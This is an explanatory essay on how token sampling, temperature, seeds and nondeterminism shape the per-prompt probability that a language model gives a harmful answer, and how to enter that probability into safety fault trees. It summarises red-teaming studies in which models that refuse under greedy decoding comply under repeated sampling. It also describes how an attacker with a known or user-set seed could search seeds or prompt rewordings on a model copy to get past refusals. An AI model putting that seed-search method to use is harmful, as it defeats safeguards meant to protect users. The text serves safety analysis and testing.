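# Sampling randomness and per-prompt failure probabilities in generative models

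## How a language model samples an answer, and what a fault tree needs from it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next piece, and the software around it picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Usually only the wording differs, but occasionally the substance does too, so a model can answer a request safely a thousand times and then answer the same request harmfully.

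A fault tree is a standard tool in safety engineering. It is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into its causes so that an analyst can compute the event's probability, and each cause at the bottom needs a probability of its own. Someone drawing a fault tree for a product that uses a language model therefore needs a probability for "the model gives a harmful answer". It is not obvious which number to use, because a harmful answer can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlucky random draw when the model samples its answer, and a single overall failure rate mixes the two. From here on, the model version, the sampling settings and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's input) stay fixed, so none of the variation comes from changes to the product.

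### From scores to an answer

The pieces of text are tokens: words, or fragments of words. For a given prompt the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that divides every score before exponentiation. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) traces the method to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues. Raising T shrinks the gaps between scores, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, and lowering it does the opposite.

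Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and only two first tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. The refusal token scores 5 points higher. Only the gap between the scores affects the probabilities, so we can set the scores to 5 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 148.4 and 1, and the compliant token has probability 1 / 149.4, or 0.0067. At other temperatures the calculation is the same, except that the gap becomes 5 / T.

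| Setting | Gap after dividing by T | Probability of the compliant opening | Roughly one draw in |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |
| T = 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| T = 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.034 | 29 |
| T = 2 | 2.5 | 0.076 | 13 |
| Greedy decoding | no draw | 0 | never |

Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. People often call it temperature zero, although the formula is undefined at T = 0. Changing the temperature doesn't change the scores in the table or anything the model learned in training. But lowering it from 1 to 0.5 makes the compliant opening about 150 times rarer, and raising it from 1 to 1.5 makes the opening five times more common.

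Many systems also use top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.95 removes the compliant token at T = 1, because the refusal alone has a probability of 0.993. At T = 2 the refusal has only 0.924, so the compliant token stays in with its full 0.076, which shows that a small change in settings can make an impossible answer possible.

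An operator cannot always choose the sampling settings, and where the provider has fixed them, the operator has to accept the resulting failure probability. According to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, the temperature runs from 0 to 1 with a default of 1, and results are not fully deterministic even at 0. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company launched in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature or top-p can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

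After the first draw, the software appends the chosen token to the prompt, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Every later score therefore depends on the opening tokens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing. They also ran seven open models on 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks, noted which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, and then sampled answers to those prompts at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models. When they drew ten answers per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on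 the model, produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

Those figures support little more than the direction of the effect in the toy example. The 0.076 in the table is close to the average loss of 8.1% only by coincidence, since nobody measured the gap of 5. Most products use a temperature far below 2, and a non-refusal need not be harmful, especially since a model should answer about half of the benchmark prompts.

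### What goes into a fault tree

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*, and their account is still useful. The analyst starts with the top event, which is the thing the system must not do, and works down through its possible causes. A cause that the analyst does not break down further is a basic event. Gates join the causes. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. The tree covers one top event and the credible causes the analyst thought of, so a cause left out of the tree adds nothing to the calculated probability of the top event.

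*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail. The car fails if the engine or the battery does. If the phone fails with probability 0.8, the engine with 0.1 and the battery with 0.4, then the engine and battery both work with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The OR gate for car failure therefore has probability 0.46, and the AND gate for trip failure has probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368.

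Both steps of that calculation assume independence, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the probability of another's. Without independence, the rule for an AND gate is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the second factor can be far larger than P(B) alone. Vesely and colleagues multiply two independent failure probabilities, 10⁻² and 10⁻³, to get 10⁻⁵. If the rarer failure occurred only when the other did, the right answer would be 10⁻³, a hundred times higher. Independence is the weak point of any fault tree that contains a language model and its safeguards, because a prompt that makes the model fail may also make the safeguards fail.

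The output of an OR gate over n independent events, each with probability p, has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Analysts often add the probabilities instead, which overstates the result only slightly when they are small. For a hundred events at 0.0001 each, the formula gives 0.00995 and addition gives 0.01.

A basic event also needs a unit, and Vesely and colleagues describe two models that provide one. In the per-hour model, a component has a constant failure rate λ, and the chance that it fails within time t is 1 − exp(−λt), which is about λt when λt is small. This model fits failures caused by corrosion or contamination, which become more likely with longer exposure. In the per-demand model, the component has a fixed probability of failing each time it is called on, however long it has been idle. They note that engineers at the time used the per-hour model for most components.

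A language model belongs to the minority of components whose failures are naturally counted per demand, where a demand is one request and its answer. It produces no harmful answers when nobody sends it a prompt, and it does not wear out, given the standing assumption of a fixed version and fixed settings. An analyst who needs an hourly figure for the rest of the tree can multiply the per-demand probability by the number of requests per hour. At 0.0001 per demand and 200 requests an hour, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.02 an hour, or about one every two days. The conversion is only as accurate as the traffic estimate, and the hourly rate doubles if the number of users doubles, even though the model has not changed.

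Suppose the top event is "harmful text reaches a user", and below it an AND gate joins two basic events, "the model produces a harmful answer" and "the output filter lets it through". If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1, the product rule gives 0.001 per request. The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in determining the model's probability.

### The classifier and the language model

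The meaning of such a number is fairly clear for an older kind of machine-learning system, such as an image classifier, which takes a photograph and returns a label like "pedestrian" or "road sign". Once trained, the classifier computes the same function every time, so if it mislabels a photograph once, it will mislabel that photograph on every run. Vesely and colleagues count the throw of a die as a random experiment unless the die is loaded to land the same way every time. Running the classifier repeatedly on the same photograph is like throwing that loaded die, so it is not a random experiment.

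It still makes sense to enter a failure probability of 0.01 for the classifier, because one in a hundred of the photographs that arrive is a kind it gets wrong. The chance comes entirely from which photographs arrive. To lower this probability, an engineer has to find those photographs and either fix the classifier's behaviour on them or keep them out.

The input is a source of failure in a language model too, since some prompts are much more likely than others to bring out harm. Random sampling adds a second source. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs for each input as two axes of evaluation. They argue that most safety testing has looked at the inputs and drawn only one or a few answers to each. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests,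 without jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request at T = 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Counting a request as unsafe when at least one of 10,000 answers is flagged makes the result very sensitive to scoring errors. A scorer that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would mark well over half of all requests as unsafe. Even so, scoring errors probably don't explain the whole jump. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports a single prompt that drew a safe answer under greedy decoding but harmful completions in three of sixteen samples, far too many to attribute to such errors. Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but a tester who looked only at the greedy answer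 would have recorded a risk of zero.

### The number for one prompt and the number for all of them

The per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is the chance that one sampled answer to a prompt x is harmful. (The p in "top-p" is a different quantity.) In principle, one could compute p(x) by adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers, but there are far too many possible answers to list, so people estimate p(x) from samples.

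In the toy example, p(x) is close to 0.0067, the probability of a compliant opening, but not equal to it. Some answers that open compliantly turn vague or end in a refusal, and a few that open as refusals go on to supply what the user wanted. If 60% of compliant openings and one in 10,000 refusal openings lead to harm, then p(x) = 0.0067 × 0.6 + 0.9933 × 0.0001, or about 0.0041.

For the classifier, if p(x) is the probability of a wrong output instead of a harmful one, it is always 0 or 1. The same would be true of a language model if its greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable. When the software samples, p(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The software normally samples using a pseudo-random number generator, and whether that counts as real chance is a separate question.

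A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues used a model that grades each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. If they had set the threshold at 0.5, every p(x) would have stayed the same or risen, with no change to the language model. Howard and colleagues instead took a majority vote among three judge models. A value of p(x) therefore means little without knowing the judge, and published failure rates based on different judges are not directly comparable.

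The mean failure probability is the average of p(x) over the prompts that a system receives, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. It may not be close to p(x) for any prompt. If 99% of the traffic has p(x) = 0.0001 and the other 1% has p(x) = 0.2, the mean is 0.0021, about twenty times too high for the ordinary prompts and a hundred times too low for the dangerous ones. Errors of this size matter even in fault trees, where Vesely and colleagues write that "Extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)" but still care about the order of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can shift its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

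The 0.01 in the small tree could describe a system in which one prompt in a hundred fails every time, as with the classifier, or one in which every prompt fails on one draw in a hundred. For a single request taken from the traffic, 0.01 is right in both. If a user sends the same prompt twice, however, the chance that both answers are harmful is still 0.01 in the first system but 0.0001 in the second. An analyst who knows only the mean cannot tell which of these applies, and real products often resend prompts, through impatient users and automatic retries. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the basic event should use p(x) for a particular prompt, the mean over all prompts, or a figure that takes account of what the same prompt has already produced.

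## Whether sampling is real chance

Suppose an analyst has somehow learned that p(x) is exactly 0.01 for a certain prompt. The next answer to that prompt could still be harmful or safe, and the analyst cannot say which. The argument for treating this leftover uncertainty as chance, in the same sense as the throw of a die, runs as follows:

1. The software draws the answer from a probability distribution that the model, the prompt and the settings fix.
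2. Nothing the analyst could know beforehand settles which answer the software will draw.
3. So the uncertainty that remains once the analyst knows p(x) is aleatory, which means that it comes from chance in the process itself.

Premise 1 is nearly true for any product with fixed settings. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because computers usually generate random numbers with a fixed calculation.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

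The word "aleatory" comes from *alea*, Latin for a dice game. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates aleatory uncertainty with a detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Even someone with a good estimate of the false-alarm rate cannot say whether an alarm will occur on a given day. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the false-alarm rate, and more data would reduce it.

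Researchers define aleatory and epistemic uncertainty differently. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) make both depend on the modeler, who classes uncertainty as epistemic if they see a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory otherwise.

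Under the first definition, a language model's sampling draws hardly qualify as aleatory, since the program that makes them contains no chance, but under the second they qualify as long as the analyst cannot foresee them. The second is more useful for a fault tree, because the first, applied strictly, would also exclude a coin toss, which obeys the laws of mechanics and which someone with good enough measurements could predict. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reviews popular definitions from machine learning and finds that they contradict each other, so usage in that field does not settle the choice.

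The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the distinction to fault trees in its guidance NUREG-1855. Fault trees already represent aleatory uncertainty, since they treat component failures and human errors as random events with given probabilities. The guidance is about epistemic uncertainty, which it divides into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. For a language model, not knowing the value of p(x) is parameter uncertainty. Doubt about whether two answers to one prompt are independent is model uncertainty, and the possibility that nobody thought to include some kind of prompt is completeness uncertainty.

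Li and colleagues show how the two kinds combine in a calculation. A structure has an average strength of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and an average load of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.0027. That result depends on the accuracy of all four numbers. If the average strength were really 45, the same formula would give 0.010, nearly four times as much. More measurements would settle whether the average is 50 or 45, but they would not stop the load from varying. Similarly, testing a prompt more often reduces the uncertainty about p(x) but leaves the next draw as uncertain as before.

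Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty can also lead an analyst to underestimate the probability of repeated failures. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent. Suppose an analyst thinks p(x) for one prompt is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, so the best single estimate is 0.0505. Squaring that gives a probability of 0.0026 that two answers in a row are harmful. The correct probability is the average of 0.001² and 0.1², which is 0.0050, about twice as high. The draws are independent for any fixed p(x), but a harmful first answer raises the probability that p(x) is 0.1 from 50% to 99%, which makes a second harmful answer more likely.

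### Seeds

A pseudorandom number generator is an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. In the toy example with the 5-point gap, the software would generate a number between 0 and 1 and choose the compliant opening if the number fell below 0.0067. The same seed gives the same number, so the software chooses the same opening and the same later tokens. If the operator logs the seed, anyone with the log, the model and the same software can in principle reproduce the answer.

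Premise 2 is about what someone could know beforehand, and a draw can be replayed only afterwards. An analyst who draws a fault tree in March does not know what request will arrive in June or what seed the software will pick for it. A logged seed makes a past draw reproducible, but the next draw is as uncertain as ever, so logging seeds is no reason to stop using p(x).

A replay with the same seed can still produce a different response. Willison (2025), a software blogger, mentions how often people ask why this happens. The random numbers are the same, but small rounding differences can change the model's scores. For illustration, suppose rounding moves the gap in the toy example from 5 to 5.01. The threshold for the compliant opening would move from 0.00669 to 0.00663, and the opening would change only if the random number fell between those values, about once in 15,000 draws. If each of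 the 1,000 tokens in a long answer carried the same risk, about 6% of replays would diverge somewhere.

The same rounding makes premise 1 slightly false, because the distribution depends on a little more than the model, the prompt and the settings. But in this example the rounding changes the probability of the compliant opening by only 1%, which is negligible to an analyst who cares about orders of magnitude.

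Premise 2 fails outright if the operator uses the same seed for every request, perhaps to make tests repeatable. Apart from rounding differences, a prompt then produces the same output every time, so anyone can learn that output by running the prompt once.

It also fails, more dangerously, when an attacker knows the seed and has a copy of the model, which anyone can get if the developer has published it. In the toy example, the prompt with p(x) = 0.0041 gives a harmful answer for about one seed in 244. If the product lets users supply the seed, the attacker can try seeds on the copy until one works, then send the product a single request with that seed. If the seed is fixed but known, the attacker can change the prompt's spacing or greeting until some version gives a harmful answer, which takes about as many tries if each version has a similar p(x). Either way, the live product fails almost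 every time on a request to which the analyst had assigned a failure probability of 0.0041.

In that case the analyst still doesn't know the draw, so premise 2 requires more than ignorance. The seed must also be independent of whatever led the user to send that prompt, because p(x) is an average over seeds and gives the right probability for a request only if neither the seed nor the prompt was chosen to suit the other. A fresh, unpredictable seed for each request meets this condition, provided the operator keeps it secret at least until the answer is complete.

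### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw, because of how computers add. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model's scores come from very long sums, so a different order of addition gives slightly different scores.

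Thinking Machines Lab reports that a common explanation for why a model's output varies between identical runs is mostly wrong. The explanation is that graphics processors spread a sum over many cores, which might finish in an unpredictable order. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip gave results identical to the last bit, and computing a model's scores typically involves no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

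The company attributes the variation to other users' requests. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. To stay fast, the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't see or control what others send.

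To measure the effect, the company asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

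This fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions, which the company had done little to optimise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, built deterministic serving on the same idea. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors also affect greedy answers. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain.

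None of this shows that greedy decoding often flips between refusing and complying. Both birthplaces in the Feynman experiment are correct, and the experiment did not test for harm. In the toy example, a change of 0.01 in the scores can't reverse a gap of 5. Rounding could decide between refusal and compliance at the first token only if the two openings were almost tied. Near-ties later in a long answer seem to be common, since the experiment produced 80 versions, but most of them may affect only the wording. Under greedy decoding, p(x) is probably 0 or 1 for most prompts and between 0 and 1 for a few.

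For those few prompts, the analyst can treat the variation as aleatory as long as the operator keeps the ordinary software, because nobody can foresee the server's load when a future request arrives. An engineer could remove the variation by installing batch-invariant routines, but that doesn't make it epistemic. Installing them changes the system, as lowering the temperature does, whereas reducing epistemic uncertainty means learning more about the existing system. Server load is still a poorer source of chance than a fresh seed because it follows the time of day, so two requests sent a second apart may well meet similar conditions and fail together.

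### Where the risk goes when the answer is fixed

Perfectly deterministic decoding makes every p(x) either 0 or 1, as with the image classifier, so all the risk comes from prompts that fail every time. This does not necessarily lower the mean of p(x), though it can look like an improvement because a prompt that gives a safe output in a test will always give a safe output.

The clearest case is an operator who picks one seed at random and uses it for every request. Let f(x, s) be 1 if seed s gives a harmful answer to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Then p(x) is the average of f(x, s) over all seeds. Once the operator has fixed s, the mean failure probability is the average of f(x, s) over the prompts in the traffic. Before the operator picks s, the expected value of that mean is the average of p(x), the same as with fresh seeds. With 10,000 equally common prompts that each had p(x) = 0.01, the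 operator should expect about 100 prompts that always fail and 9,900 that never do. The operator could try many seeds and keep the one with the fewest failures in testing, but most of the improvement would disappear on prompts outside the test.

Unlike fixing a randomly chosen seed, greedy decoding can raise or lower the mean failure probability. It eliminates the risk from a prompt like the one in the toy example, where refusal is far more likely than compliance. But suppose another prompt has two possible refusal openings with probability 0.3 each and one compliant opening with probability 0.4. Sampling refuses 60% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks the compliant opening because it is the most likely of the three. If one prompt in 50 is like this, every compliant opening leads to harm, and the other prompts are safe, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raises the mean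 failure probability from 0.008 to 0.02.

Angell and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of their 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding, or about five requests. If decoding were perfectly repeatable, each of the five would get the same harmful answer no matter who sent it. A tester would need only one run per prompt to find such a failure and one more to check the repair. An attacker could also pass the prompt on to other people, knowing that it would work for them.

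### Software faults and operator errors

Nuclear engineers have had to include computer programs and people in fault trees, although neither fits easily, and a sampled language model has something in common with both.

Garrett and Apostolakis (1999), in *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems*, start from the premise that software behaviour is not probabilistic, and they trace part of the apparent uncertainty to the input. Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues (2006), in *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, describe how a programming error lies dormant until a specific set of conditions triggers it. They call these conditions the error-forcing context, a term they take from Garrett and Apostolakis. Backup channels that run the same software are little help, because the context that triggers the fault in one triggers it in all.

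In 2008 the NRC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to gather an expert panel to decide whether software belonged in probabilistic models. NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) records the panel's view that "Software failure is basically a deterministic process". The panel still agreed that failure probabilities for software are meaningful, because nobody knows enough to account for everything that leads to a failure. An analyst needs, among other things, the operational profile, which gives the probability of each possible input. In the report's example, an input is 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. If a hidden fault responds only to 0, the program fails on 30% of demands because that is how often the triggering input occurs, even though the program itself is deterministic.

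For human operators, the NRC developed a different method, A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which is a structured search for unsafe acts and the error-forcing contexts behind them. These contexts combine the state of the plant with influences on the operator's performance. In a letter on the method, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards quotes its definition of such a context as "a situation in which human error is likely". An operator in that situation may still act correctly, so the context only makes failure more likely, whereas an error-forcing context in software guarantees it.

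One formula covers both:

P(failure) = Σ P(context) × P(failure given context)

The sum runs over all the contexts that can arise. The second factor, the probability of failure in a given context, is always 0 or 1 for conventional software but can be anything in between for a person. If a dangerous context arises on one demand in 100, a program with a fault there fails with probability 0.01, while an operator who errs in that context three times in ten fails with probability 0.003. The same sum gives the mean failure probability of a language model, with the prompt as the context and p(x) as the second factor.

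There is a good case for comparing generative models to software. A model's learned parameters don't change between requests, and its calculations are repeatable once the seed and the order of addition are fixed. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so a second copy is a much less effective backup than a different model might be. Developers can also search for dangerous prompts as software engineers search for inputs that trigger a bug. If nearly all of a model's harmful answers came from prompts that almost always produce one, with p(x) close to 1, the comparison would be accurate enough for most purposes, even with sampling turned on.

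But sampled models also fail on prompts that they usually handle safely. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports one such prompt. For these prompts, treating the second factor as 0 or 1 gives the wrong result when there is more than one draw. Suppose p(x) = 0.3 and two copies of the model answer the same prompt with separate seeds. Both answers are harmful with probability 0.09, whereas two copies of a conventional program would fail together or not at all. Rewording the prompt also makes an error more or less likely without determining whether it happens, much as working conditions do for an operator.

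The human-error method had trouble with mild contexts, and the same problem arises with language models. The NRC committee pointed out that the ATHEANA report elsewhere allowed an error-forcing context to be so weak that it did not raise the probability of an unsafe act, which contradicts the definition. A model that gives a harmful answer to ordinary prompts once in 10,000 draws is failing without an error-forcing context. Searching for triggers won't explain those failures, because no particular feature of the prompt causes them.

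How much the label matters depends on the calculation. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) also found it hard to say which uncertainties were aleatory in a risk analysis built on a deterministic model. Its report mentions the view that the ambiguity is unimportant if it does not affect the decision. Here it matters only when the same prompt is run more than once. So the human form of the calculation, which lets p(x) take any value, is the better default for a model that samples with fresh seeds, and the software form suits a model whose answers are fixed.

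The comparison with people is weaker for repeated attempts. An operator who has just made a mistake may notice it and take more care, or may be flustered and make another. A model that receives the same prompt in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer, so p(x) is the same each time. A tester can therefore estimate p(x) by sending the same prompt thousands of times, which is not possible with an operator in an emergency.

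## The failure probability of one fixed prompt

To estimate p(x), a tester sends one prompt many times and counts the harmful answers. The count is useful only if every answer comes from the same distribution and faces the same judge, so the definition has to include both:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) h(x, y)

The sum runs over every possible answer y. P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x at the chosen sampling settings, and h(x, y) is 1 if the judge counts that answer as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge is a model that samples its verdicts, h(x, y) is the probability of a "harmful" verdict.

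Here x means everything the model receives, including the system prompt, earlier turns, any documents the software adds, and the user's latest message. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 313 harmful requests to the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each. With a short system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests, 4 of the requests drew at least one unsafe answer. Without it, 36 of the same requests did. An analyst who knows only what the user typed therefore can't say what p(x) is.

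### Ten thousand answers per request

Angell and colleagues tested five models on their 313 harmful requests. For each model, the table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

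The two columns differ in settings as well as in the number of answers, so part of the jump may come from turning off greedy decoding. A single answer per request at T = 1 would be a cleaner baseline. Repetition clearly matters too, since Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

The right-hand column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, not the failure probability of any one request. A request with p(x) = 0.001 is almost certain to produce a harmful answer in that many draws, one with p(x) = 0.0001 has a 63% chance, and one with p(x) = 0.00001 has a 10% chance. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore roughly the share of requests with p(x) above 0.0001. Within that group, the column doesn't distinguish a request that fails once in 10,000 answers from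 one that fails nine times in ten.

According to *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), however, a moderate number of samples is often enough to reveal most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice, and larger budgets mainly add cost. Whether a moderate number is enough depends on how rare a failure the analyst needs to detect. Fifty draws are plenty for finding a model's weak spots, since they will expose a prompt with p(x) = 0.05 about 92% of the time. They are far too few for estimating a probability of 0.0001 for a fault tree, because they will expose a prompt with that failure probability only about 0.5% of the time.

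Broadwater and Broadwater also tested a much larger set of prompts, 5,694 from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, at the low temperature of 0.2. They drew five answers to each prompt, and then 150 new answers to each in a separate run. Qwen's share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. For another small model, Gemma 3n E4B, the share of unsafe answers stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

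The share of unsafe answers stayed steady because an average over many prompts is unbiased even with one answer per prompt. A tester who wants the mean failure probability should therefore use additional samples to test more prompts. Estimating the failure probability of a particular prompt requires repeating it.

Repeating every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, and most of the extra answers are safe. To see whether a tester could better choose which prompts to repeat, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a small statistical model on the first five answers to predict which apparently clean prompts would fail later. Of Qwen's 4,923 clean prompts, 16.0% later produced an unsafe answer. Among the tenth that the statistical model ranked as riskiest, 40.8% did. Picking the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. But a low rank doesn't prove that a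 prompt is safe, since about three quarters of the later failures were outside the riskiest tenth.

### The effect of temperature

In the toy example with the 5-point gap, a higher temperature always made compliance more likely. Measurements on real models are less tidy.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, first tested Gemma 3n E4B alone. Its failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same three figures and has the same author, method and four models in its main comparison. The two papers are versions of one study, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

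The two papers disagree about how temperature affected failures. The shorter conference paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps*, claims that failures rose with temperature there too. In the longer paper, Broadwater compares temperatures using the same prompts and equal numbers of answers, and finds that between temperatures 0 and 0.8 the failure rate was roughly flat for three of the models and fell from about 0.08 to about 0.03 for the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. This matching makes the longer paper the better guide. Its count of about 90 prompts, which fits its design of five prompts from each of 18 risk categories, is also more believable than the shorter paper's count of about 225.

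The shorter paper also claims that testing with few samples systematically underestimates the risk. That is true of the number of prompts that a tester sees fail, but not of the average failure rate, which stayed steady at 7.5% in the AIR-Bench runs.

The drop for GPT-OSS-20B probably has little to do with safety. Broadwater counts an answer as a failure if it is unsafe or incoherent. At temperature zero, 6.1% of the model's answers were incoherent, and only 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse a harmful request. The drop was about 5 percentage points, so at least 3 of those points must have come from fewer incoherent answers.

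Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models on 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge classified each answer as refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 0, the verdict varied across seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 requests with varying verdicts at this temperature varied only because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature 1, the verdict varied for 13% to 24% of requests, but full compliance was at its lowest, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to be useful.

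Verdicts can also vary more while compliance falls for a simpler reason. A higher temperature raises the probability of the less likely openings, so a prompt that the model nearly always refuses gets a few more compliant answers, and a prompt that it nearly always complies with gets a few more refusals. The average of p(x) can rise or fall, depending on how many prompts of each kind the test contains.

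Larsen recommends three samples per prompt at low temperatures, and more at higher ones, to find the majority verdict. Estimating the probability of a rare failure is a different task. If a prompt has p(x) = 0.01, its majority verdict is safe, but three samples will contain no failures 97% of the time.

A failure rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. At temperature zero, Gemma 3n E4B's rate was 5.5% on Broadwater's first set of prompts and 19.5% on the set of about 90. At temperature 0.2, it was 0.63% on the full AIR-Bench set. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in all three tests. The choice of prompts must account for some of this thirtyfold range, but the system prompts and the judge's instructions may also have differed.

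### From a count to an interval

Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers to one prompt are harmful. The natural estimate of p(x) is 10 / 10,000 = 0.001. If the draws are independent, the number of failures K in n draws follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n draws fail, and p means p(x). The estimate K / n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n), which is 0.00032 here, or about a third of the estimate. For rare failures this relative error is close to 1 / √k, so precision depends on how many failures the tester has seen. Getting the relative error down to 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100,000 draws at this failure rate.

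Many people would now go 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, which gives a 95% interval from 0.00038 to 0.0016. This shortcut is unreliable when failures are few. With a single failure in 10,000 draws, it puts the lower end below zero. The exact method, which bears the names of the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, avoids this by working from the binomial formula directly:

1. For the lower end, find the value of p at which 10 or more failures would occur with a probability of 2.5%. It is 0.00048.
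2. For the upper end, find the value of p at which 10 or fewer failures would occur with a probability of 2.5%. It is 0.0018.

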